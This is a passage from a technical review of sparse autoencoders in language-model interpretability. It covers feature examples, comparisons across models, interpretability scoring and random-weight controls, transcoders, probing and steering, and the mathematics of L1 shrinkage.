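The DNA feature's correlation with the computed score is 0.8, and most of the disagreement comes from the score. The score treats DNA as a random string of four letters, so it misses "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the feature fires on it. The feature also fires on the characters that introduce a sequence, as in 5'-TCT. Those characters are not DNA, but DNA follows them, and switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting that DNA. In a sample of cases where feature and score disagreed, the feature pointed to DNA in all but two. A low correlation can therefore mean that the score is too crude, which Bricken and colleagues give as the main reason their base64 feature reaches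 only 0.38.

### Kinds of feature

Features for Arabic and DNA are *context features*, which fire on many tokens within one type of text. Many others are *token-in-context features*, which fire on one token in one type of text. The smallest dictionary, A/0, has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing and one for "<" in HTML. The much larger A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

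Bricken and colleagues had not expected to find features for combinations such as "the" in physics text. A simpler arrangement would have one feature for "the" and one for physics, with both active on "the" in a physics paper. The SAE may be merging two variables that the model represents separately, since the L1 penalty favours codes with fewer active features. But the combination may also help the model predict the next token. If "the" and physics have separate features, their effects on the logits add up. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that the best prediction raises the logit of "Lagrangian" by 2 after "the" in general, by 3 in physics text in general, and by 9 after "the" in physics text. Two separate features can only raise it by $2 + 3 = 5$ in the last case, while a feature for the combination can supply the other 4. Bricken and colleagues believe that this second explanation is at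 least partly right, but they have not run an experiment that distinguishes it from the first.

In a one-layer model, we can describe every feature by what it predicts as well as by what activates it, and its predictions sometimes describe it better. For example, the feature for "the" in mathematics raises the logits of nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter". It fires most strongly on "the", but also on "this" and "special". These activations make sense together as points in mathematical text where the rest of a noun phrase is about to follow.

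Some features are much narrower. One in run A/2 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In A/4, a series of features follows part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", found at the top of many open-source software files. These features respond to very specific points in the text and are nearly binary, so the model seems to have memorised the phrase. Bricken and colleagues saw this only in dictionaries with many features.

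### Chains of features

When a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next prediction. One feature can therefore activate another through the text, even in a single-layer model.

Programmers often write the names of constants as all-caps words joined by underscores, as in ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In run A/0, feature 207 fires on the all-caps words and makes an underscore more likely. If the model then produces an underscore, feature 358 fires on it and makes another all-caps word more likely. If the model produces that word, feature 207 fires again, and the cycle can repeat.

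Bricken and colleagues compare such systems to finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. In the simplest kind, a single feature predicts text that activates it again, as when a base64 feature predicts more base64. Tamil text needs two features, because the tokeniser usually splits a Tamil character into a first token that roughly identifies the script and a second that identifies the character. One feature fires on first tokens and predicts second tokens, and the other fires on second tokens and predicts first tokens. For HTML, they drew a system of four features that can produce text such as an opening tag, a line break, some indentation and another tag.

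These chains differ from circuits in the usual sense, in which one part of a network feeds into another. The model learned to predict text written by people, in which capitals and underscores alternate. Features 207 and 358 each help with one of those predictions, but the model did not learn them as a pair. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which can train a model on text it generates itself, might produce features that have actually adapted to each other.

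The examples are this tidy partly because A/0 has only 512 features. In A/1, many of these features split into several narrower ones, and the HTML system becomes much more complicated.

### How features spread across neurons

The Arabic feature's decoder vector has 27 sizeable entries, which is not unusual. In his replication on a one-layer model, Neel Nanda found that about 92% of features were spread over many neurons. A single neuron was enough to account for the decoder vectors of about 4% of features, and two to ten neurons were enough for another 4%.

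An SAE can show that an MLP layer represents Arabic script without showing how the layer detects it. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its input, so explaining why a feature is active requires accounting for every neuron that contributes to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give this as a reason why it is difficult to trace computations through MLP layers with SAE features. If 27 ReLU neurons contribute to a feature, they can be on or off in about 134 million combinations, although most of these may never occur.

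The neuron axes still matter. If the feature directions were unrelated to the neurons, the entries of a decoder vector would look like draws from a normal distribution. For almost all features, Nanda found more extreme entries than a normal distribution would produce. He also could not rule out that training adds noise to the decoder vectors, in which case the true features might involve far fewer neurons than the 92% figure suggests.

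### Two transformers compared

Bricken and colleagues compared transformers A and B, which differ only in their random starting weights, by matching each feature in A/1 to the feature in B/1 whose activations correlate with it most closely over about 41 million tokens. The correlation is 0.91 for the Arabic feature and 0.92 for the DNA feature. The median across all features, excluding those that never or almost never fire, is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two transformers. The squared correlation is the share of variance a match accounts for, about 52% for the median feature and 21% for the median neuron. Part of the gap might arise because each feature has 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512.

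The agreement between the two SAEs makes it unlikely that most features are accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they are the layer's true features, because both SAEs have the same design and L1 penalty and could distort the true features in the same way. Half of the features also have a best match below 0.72, either because the SAEs split the same information into different features or because the two transformers learned different things.

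Features could also agree because both transformers process the same text. To see how much structure comes from the text alone, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in transformer A and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the researchers found no interpretation of them that made much sense. They concluded that the trained model adds structure that is not in the distribution of tokens, although this conclusion depends on their own interpretation of the features.

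Two features can fire on the same tokens but have different logit weights. The two Arabic features' activations correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. In an extreme case, two features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predict the full stop after it. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. Both features strongly raise the full stop's logit, and they differ on the thousands of tokens that were already implausible, where small changes hardly affect the prediction.

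Bricken and colleagues also compared features by their effect on the token that actually came next, multiplying each activation by the feature's logit weight for that token. Features with similar activations usually had similar values on this measure too. So the matched features mostly help with the same predictions, even when their full lists of logit weights look different.

Less similar models also provide some informal evidence. Earlier Anthropic models with a different activation function had individual neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals, and run A/0 has a feature for each of these.

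### MLP layers in deeper models

A feature's effect on the logits is easier to measure in a one-layer model, because the MLP layer's output goes almost directly to the logits. In a deeper model, later layers transform what a feature adds to the residual stream, so $w_i$ leaves out part of the feature's effect.

*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early experiment in which Logan Smith trained an SAE on the 2,048 MLP activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. One feature fired on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, but not on the one that closes it. Ablating the feature changed the model's predictions mainly on LaTeX tokens, improving some and worsening others. Smith also converted the feature's direction straight into logits, but the results were not meaningful,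 either for this feature or for the ten he considered most reliable.

The LaTeX feature also responded weakly to a dollar sign used for money. It fired at 0.14 on the dollar sign in a phrase about a "$100 billion tariff", compared with 5 on a strong example. To test whether it distinguished mathematics from money, Smith put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the phrase "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most tended to relate to money. He estimated that the feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on how he counted. His figure of more than 600 features is tentative. He checked 70 by hand, for about two minutes each, and chose those with the closest match in a second dictionary.

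Cunningham and colleagues describe their results on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M as mixed. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons. Results were better in the early layers. Using separate encoder and decoder weights also kept more features active, but the team still could not reliably learn an overcomplete dictionary for the middle and later layers.

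It's hard to say whether the layers or the training caused this. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used 8.2 billion and restarted features that had stopped firing. *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes an L1-penalised SAE on a middle MLP layer of a language model, trained on 12.3 billion tokens. The SAE had 8,192 features, four times the width of the activations. According to the paper, over 93% of the interpretable features kept their meaning on new text. That percentage excludes features that could not be interpreted, so it does not measure how much of the dictionary was usable.

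Other researchers train SAEs on the MLP layer's output $y$ instead of the hidden vector $x$. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They used an L1 penalty and an expansion factor of 64. To find how many of the resulting features the model needs to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", they kept a chosen set of features and replaced all the others with their average values. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, whereas preserving half of that performance took about 1,500 neurons.

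That comparison overstates the advantage of features, because an error term includes everything that an SAE fails to reconstruct at one place in the model and can therefore carry much more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, performance fell sharply. Removing those of the MLP and attention layers reduced it less, which suggests that the features from these layers capture much of the information needed for the task. The comparison with neurons covers all parts of the model together, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from the MLP layers.

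The closest look at the hidden vector $x$ in larger models comes from a different method. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, studied MLP activations in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They put the activation vectors side by side in a matrix $A$ and looked for two smaller matrices with

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

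Each column of $Z$ is a feature's direction across the neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each feature on each token. This method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, needs no encoder because it solves for $Y$ along with $Z$. Shafran and colleagues kept only the largest entries in each column of $Z$ and set the rest to zero, which limits the number of neurons in each feature rather than penalising the number of active features.

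With 100 features per layer, more than three quarters of the features responded more to newly written sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. The researchers also amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Their features scored better than SAE features at every layer tested.

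This does not show that SAEs are the wrong tool for $x$. The SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on $x$ used the same small dataset and had only 100 features, so they were far from overcomplete. The large public SAEs in the comparison were trained on the layer's output instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the method as competitive in small tests and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

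The study also shows how related features share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others, with two small exceptions. A core neuron responds to several features, but those features have related meanings, unlike the citations and Korean text that share a neuron in the one-layer model. The study shows that features confined to a limited set of neurons can have clear effects, but not whether the features that SAEs find would be just as clear with fewer neurons.

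Newer collections of SAEs cover every MLP layer of a model, but they also use the layer's output. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, giving each feature a learned threshold and penalising L0 instead of L1. To test the SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, they replaced a layer's output with its reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The model kept most of its original performance for layers 0 and 1, much less for layers 2 to 4, and gradually more for deeper layers. The residual stream showed the same pattern, so He and colleagues think it reflects stages in the model's computation rather than something particular to MLP layers. They suggest that layers 2 to 4 mix features more strongly, but did not test this.

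## How interpretability is measured, and what the scores miss

The Arabic and DNA features are hand-picked examples. To judge the typical feature, researchers need measures that work across a whole dictionary. An SAE can reach a low training loss with features that nobody can interpret, so the loss can't serve as such a measure.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to measure the total information in the autoencoder and the data, reasoning that the best dictionary gives the shortest description. The results did not match their impressions of the features. Runs with hundreds of features active per token could score better than much sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations better. The team relied instead on several partial measures. Their scores for individual features in run A/1 leave out the 460 features, of 4,096, that fired on fewer than one token in a million or not at all.

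### Scoring by hand

In the blinded test of features and neurons, the annotator first interpreted each unit using its activations and the output tokens it makes more likely, then gave points for five questions.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the output tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
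| If some of those output tokens don't fit, is there a clear gap in effect size between them and the ones that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, not 15, because the fourth question does not apply when the third gets full marks. A total of 12 could come from full marks on the first two questions and 2 points each for output tokens and specificity.

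Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's or neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. The annotator scored intervals separately, but always against the same overall interpretation of the feature or neuron. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The scores are not independent, since each feature or neuron contributed about 2.5 on average. Blinding is also limited, because an annotator who has looked at many neurons may recognise one by its jumbled examples.

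A made-up example shows why the weaker intervals matter. Suppose a unit's activation is the projection of the input onto a direction that has a cosine of 0.95 with the true feature for Arabic and 0.31 with an unrelated one for recipes. If each true feature reaches a strength of 10, the unit's activation is 9.5 on the strongest Arabic tokens and 3.1 on the strongest recipe tokens. Someone who looks at just the top 20 examples will see only Arabic, because the recipes are all in the bottom third of the range.

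The interpretations in the blinded test fit strong activations better than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some features may point slightly away from the correct direction.

### Scoring with a language model

A language model can score thousands of features, whereas a person can score a few hundred. In the usual method, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes an explanation of a feature, and then a model uses only that explanation to predict where the feature fires. The score is higher when the predictions are more accurate.

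Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 for both steps. For each feature, they gave it 49 short examples, with activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Ten examples came from the top activation interval, 24 from the lower intervals and five from random text. The last ten showed the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, but in other contexts, to help prevent explanations such as "fires on *the*" for a feature that fires on "the" only in text about machine learning. They also gave Claude the output tokens that the feature makes most and least likely.

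In a new conversation, Claude used the explanation to predict activations on 60 other examples of nine tokens each. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true activations, which compares only their rank order. A score of 1 means the predictions put the tokens in exactly the right order. Features scored clearly higher than neurons.

How much higher features score than neurons depends on the choice of examples. Most features fire on fewer than one token in a thousand, so random text would contain hardly any activations to predict. The 60 examples therefore include far more activating tokens than ordinary text does. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to correct for this, many features' scores fell to near zero, while neurons' scores changed much less. After reweighting, nearly all the weight falls on tokens where the feature is inactive, so even a few false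 positives ruin a score. The reweighted score measures how well an explanation picks out the feature's rare tokens in ordinary text, whereas the original measures how well it ranks tokens in a sample rich in activations.

Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, so later work often uses yes-or-no questions instead. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

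The same explanations can also be tested by using them to predict a feature's effects on the next token. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude an explanation and 100 tokens, and asked which tokens could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Half were random, and half were drawn from the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, excluding the top ten, which Claude had seen when it wrote the explanation. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the explanations drew on those top ten tokens, the test shows that they extend to other tokens, but not that a feature's effects can be predicted from its activations alone.

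### Loss recovered

All of these scores apply to one feature at a time. A dictionary could consist of perfectly clear features and still leave out most of what the layer does. Loss recovered measures how much of the layer's contribution to prediction the dictionary preserves. Let $L_{\text{orig}}$ be the language model's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ its loss when zeros replace them. Then

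$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}} .$$

Suppose the model has a loss of 3.00, which rises to 4.00 without the MLP layer and to 3.21 with the reconstruction. Removing the layer raises the loss by 1.00, and the reconstruction avoids 0.79 of that increase, so loss recovered is 79%. The losses in this example are made up, but 79% is the actual figure for A/1.

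The main objection is that the baseline can make any replacement look good. Setting every activation to zero removes the layer's average output as well as everything that varies from token to token. The rest of the network was trained with that average present, so the loss with the activations set to zero can be very high. If replacing the activations with their average instead gave a loss of 3.50 in the example, the same reconstruction would recover only $(3.50 - 3.21)/(3.50 - 3.00) = 58\%$.

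Bricken and colleagues consider their 79% figure an overestimate. In informal experiments, they could reach similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. They also expect the remaining 21% to be harder to explain, because it probably depends on a long tail of rare features.

Loss recovered does not depend on whether anyone understands the features. In a stricter test, a language model would predict each feature's activations from its explanation, and the reconstruction would be computed from those predictions, so a bad explanation would also raise the loss. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

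### Models with random weights

High scores are evidence about the language model only if a model that has learned nothing scores lower. Bricken and colleagues checked this with their shuffled version of transformer A, and its features had a higher median automated score than those of A/1.

The reason is that the shuffled model's features fall into two groups. In one group, each feature fires on a single token, and an explanation like "fires on *file*" is easy to write and to predict from. A/1 has single-token features too, but fewer, and their weak activations are more varied. Among the other features, the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons, and A/1's scored higher. So the median mostly reflected how many single-token features each dictionary had.

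The trained model did score higher on measures that take a feature's effects into account. In the output-token test, median accuracy was 74% for A/1, 53% for neurons and 50% for the shuffled model. A/1 also scored higher on the human rubric, partly because the rubric gives points for sensible output tokens. Features with random output weights can earn these points only by luck, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the features' activations are meaningful.

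Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a token repeated.

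Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features per SAE, then judged whether highlighted tokens activated each feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights. The control with random vectors scored close to chance. This suggests that consistent token identities are enough to produce good scores, even when the layers above them have learned nothing.

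Heap and colleagues give examples of these features. In layer 12 of an untrained model, one feature fires on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. In layer 8 of the trained model, another fires on "Development" and "Authority" in names such as "Economic Development Authority".

To measure this difference, they looked at how each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

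$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in random models it generally stayed low. Trained models also had features with both high entropy and high scores, which means these features fire on many different tokens that have something in common. An average score across all features doesn't show this group.

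It may seem odd that a random network has anything for an SAE to find. But suppose that the input already has the form $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of values, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed, but the values in $z$ are the same and just as sparse. An SAE can therefore find structure from the text that has passed through the random layers. Random layers may also add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues fed unstructured Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, the output was almost as easy to code sparsely as the output from data with sparse structure. They leave open which explanation matters more.

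Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and some readers thought it undermined the whole method. One participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results are valid but that the scoring method partly explains them. That explanation fits the single-token features in the shuffled model. In earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language, where concepts are usually rare and therefore sparse.

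Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. They also cite the one-layer experiment of Bricken and colleagues as a case in which automated scores separated trained from random models. In that experiment, the activation scores separated the two only when single-token features were excluded.

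### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model but prevents part of the SAE from being trained freely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three such restrictions on SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the decoder vectors are random and fixed. In the second, they can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder rows are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

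They compared reconstruction by explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. They also tested causal editing. For example, they changed the features on the word "Paris" so that the model placed the city in Japan, and checked that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stayed the same. The results below are for SAEs with 160 or more active features per token.

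| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random fixed decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The SAE in the second row, the most striking of the results, is much less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so every decoder vector can move a long way towards a useful direction. When the directions were completely fixed, both scores fell substantially.

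Korznikov and colleagues also scored features by how well GPT-4o-mini could describe them and by how well a single feature could predict a property of the text, such as its topic or sentiment. Both tests depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is random, so it is not too surprising that an SAE with a random decoder matched the fully trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 on the second test.

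The SAE with the random encoder is a harder test for these measures. Its accuracy at predicting properties was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. A few features will match almost any property by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. But only about 30% of its features had description scores above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. So description scores distinguished learned from random activation patterns, even though they barely distinguished the trained SAE from the one with nearly random directions.

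Korznikov and colleagues also tested four recent SAE designs on synthetic data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, found 43%. When all the true features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

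None of the four designs uses an L1 penalty, but Heap and colleagues also tested L1-penalised SAEs on an easier problem, with 512 true features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. These SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when $\lambda$ was in the right range. An SAE that reconstructs its input well can therefore recover the true features either well or badly.

### Transcoders

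A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE but a different task. It takes the MLP layer's input $r$ and learns to predict the layer's output $y$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,r + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d\,f + b_d .$$

Training the transcoder reduces $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$ while an L1 penalty or another rule keeps $f$ sparse. The transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for the whole MLP layer, whereas an SAE on $x$ or $y$ only describes activations that have already been computed.

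A transcoder makes it easier to trace how a feature arises. Each transcoder feature depends on $r$ through one encoder row and one ReLU, so its inputs are easy to identify, whereas an SAE feature on $x$ can depend on many neurons.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features had better automated interpretability scores than SAE features. The two methods did about equally well on sparse probing and on tests for feature absorption, where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. Their SAEs used TopK and reconstructed the layer's output, so the comparison doesn't show how a transcoder would do against an L1-penalised SAE on $x$.

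A transcoder learns to produce the same outputs as the layer, but it may compute them differently from the 512 or more neurons it replaces, so better scores don't make it a better account of the layer. Automated scores also have the same weakness for transcoders as for SAEs, since single-token features are easy to explain in both.

### Interpretable and useful

A feature can be easy to describe but of little practical use. Researchers have tested usefulness mainly through probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal values, and steering means changing those values to influence the model's output. Both can be done simply without an SAE, by training a probe on the raw activations or steering with the difference between the average activations on text with and without a concept.

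A probe on raw activations has access to all the information in them, including what an SAE fails to reconstruct. Probes on SAE features might still do better on data unlike the training data, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. According to *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), two groups, led by Subhash Kantamneni and Lewis Smith, found in 2025 that probes on SAE features generalised poorly to such data, and Smith's group found that they did worse than probes on raw activations.

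Researchers disagree more openly about steering. The AxBench paper's title includes the claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Another paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, was a response, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website.

One defence of SAEs is that probing comparisons test them on a task they were not made for. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know which property to look for. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find features nobody was looking for. But this does not explain why a probe should do worse on new data when it uses SAE features, which are supposed to be meaningful.

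Narayanaswamy and colleagues blame the training instead. If two things usually appear together in the training text, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by merging them, but the merged feature then fails when only one of them appears. To break up such patterns, they replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. On eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, this improved the average probe score by 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on raw activations still did better.

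The test used a recent SAE design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. It was demanding because the SAE had only 4,096 features, with 20 active per token, and a larger or less sparse SAE might have narrowed the gap further. Masking improved other measures less consistently. For Pythia, it raised accuracy at predicting properties of the text using a few features from 73.5% to 75.6% when 20 features were active, but lowered it from 78.7% to 77.7% when 80 were active.

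As of 2026, neither side has a decisive result. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgement on SAEs themselves, and propose that any new design should have to beat SAEs with random parts by a clear margin. Their experiments, like those of Narayanaswamy and colleagues, used the residual stream, so we don't yet know how features of the hidden MLP activations would do on the same tests.

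## What the L1 penalty does to the features

Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute poor probing results to training that rewards an SAE for merging things that occur together. The L1 penalty is the simplest source of such a reward. It is meant to keep the number of active features low, but it penalises the size of their activations, which changes how strongly features fire, which features the dictionary contains and where they stay off. Most of these effects follow from a few lines of algebra.

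### Shrinkage

Take a token on which a single feature accounts for the whole activation vector, so that $x - b_d = a\,d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector, of length one, and $a$ is the right activation. If the SAE gives the feature the value $f$, the loss on this token is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The slope with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

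When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, raising $f$ above zero increases the loss, so the best value is zero. The penalty therefore lowers activations above $\lambda/2$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets the rest to zero. This is why the best activation in the earlier worked example, where $\lambda = 0.1$, was 1.95 instead of 2.

A better encoder would not remove the shrinkage, because the shrunken value minimises the loss and an ordinary encoder can already compute it. An encoder with row $d$ and bias $-\lambda/2$ outputs exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - \lambda/2)$.

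Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over 512 neurons, so the loss for their SAEs is

$$\frac{(a-f)^2}{512} + \lambda f, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } f = a - 256\,\lambda .$$

The reported L1 coefficient for A/5 is $\lambda = 0.004$, and A/1 uses the same value. The activation of an isolated feature in A/1 should therefore be too low by $256 \times 0.004 \approx 1.02$. If the Arabic feature fires alone at 5, the correct value is about 6, so the penalty has removed 17% of it. If it fires alone at 0.5, the correct value is about 1.5, and the penalty has removed two thirds. An isolated feature whose correct value is below 1.02 is reduced to zero.

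Shrinkage also affects ablation. Subtracting $f\,d$ leaves about 1.02 units of the feature's direction behind, so the measured effect is too small.

The amount changes when several features are active. Suppose that two features with a cosine similarity of $c$ are both active, and that each falls short of its right value by $s$. The squared error is then $s^2(2 + 2c)$, while the penalty falls by $2\lambda s$. The best trade-off is

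$$s = \frac{\lambda}{2(1+c)} .$$

At right angles ($c = 0$), each feature loses $\lambda/2$, as before. With a cosine of 0.8, each loses only $0.28\lambda$, because the two shortfalls point in nearly the same direction and their errors add up. With a cosine of −0.5, each loses $\lambda$. So no single correction restores every activation. After training, one can keep the set of active features on each token and solve for their values again without the penalty. This corrects the values of the surviving features but does not bring back those that the penalty removed.

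### Weak and rare features

The same algebra gives the value of having a feature at all. Without it, the loss on the token is $a^2$. With it, at its best activation, the loss is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The difference is

$$a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A feature that is active on a share $p$ of tokens lowers the average loss by $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$. A dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, and training favours those that lower the loss most.

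Suppose one feature is weak but common (strength 2, on 1% of tokens) and another is strong but rare (strength 5, on 0.1% of tokens). Without the L1 penalty, learning the common feature reduces the average loss by 0.04, and learning the rare one reduces it by 0.025. With a penalty coefficient of $\lambda = 2$, the reductions are 0.01 and 0.016, so the rare feature reduces the loss more. Learning a true feature whose strength never exceeds $\lambda/2$ does not reduce the loss, however often the feature occurs.

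A feature can be rare and still be above the threshold. Learning a feature of strength 5 that occurs on one token in 100,000 lowers the loss, but only by 0.00016 on average, so using its dictionary entry for almost anything else would lower the loss more. A larger dictionary reduces this competition for entries but does not change the threshold.

### Sweeping λ

The table shows what happens as $\lambda$ rises for an example token with four active true features, which are at right angles to one another and have strengths 6, 3, 1 and 0.5. The dictionary contains all four directions. The last column gives what the error would be if the features that remain active kept their full strength.

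| λ | Feature activations | L0 | Squared error | Squared error without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 3, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 9.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 26.25 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 46.25 | 46.25 |

As $\lambda$ increases, L0 falls and the reconstruction gets worse. Most of the error in the middle rows comes from shrinkage. At $\lambda = 4$, the two missing features contribute 1.25 to the error, while the lowered values of the other two contribute 8.

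Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations, including those of the first MLP layer, with a range of values for the L1 coefficient $\lambda$. They plotted the share of variance that each SAE left unexplained against the average number of active features (L0), and consistently found a smooth curve without a bump or a knee. If every token's activations consisted of about ten true features of similar strength and a little noise, the unexplained variance would fall quickly as L0 rose to ten and hardly at all after that. The resulting knee would suggest the right setting for $\lambda$. They take the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse set of directions, but add that confirming this would take many more experiments.

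The smooth curve seems to be weaker evidence than that. The example in the table above has exactly one correct set of directions, and the error still rises without a knee because the true features differ in strength. The curve does show that reconstruction error and L0 alone are not enough to choose $\lambda$.

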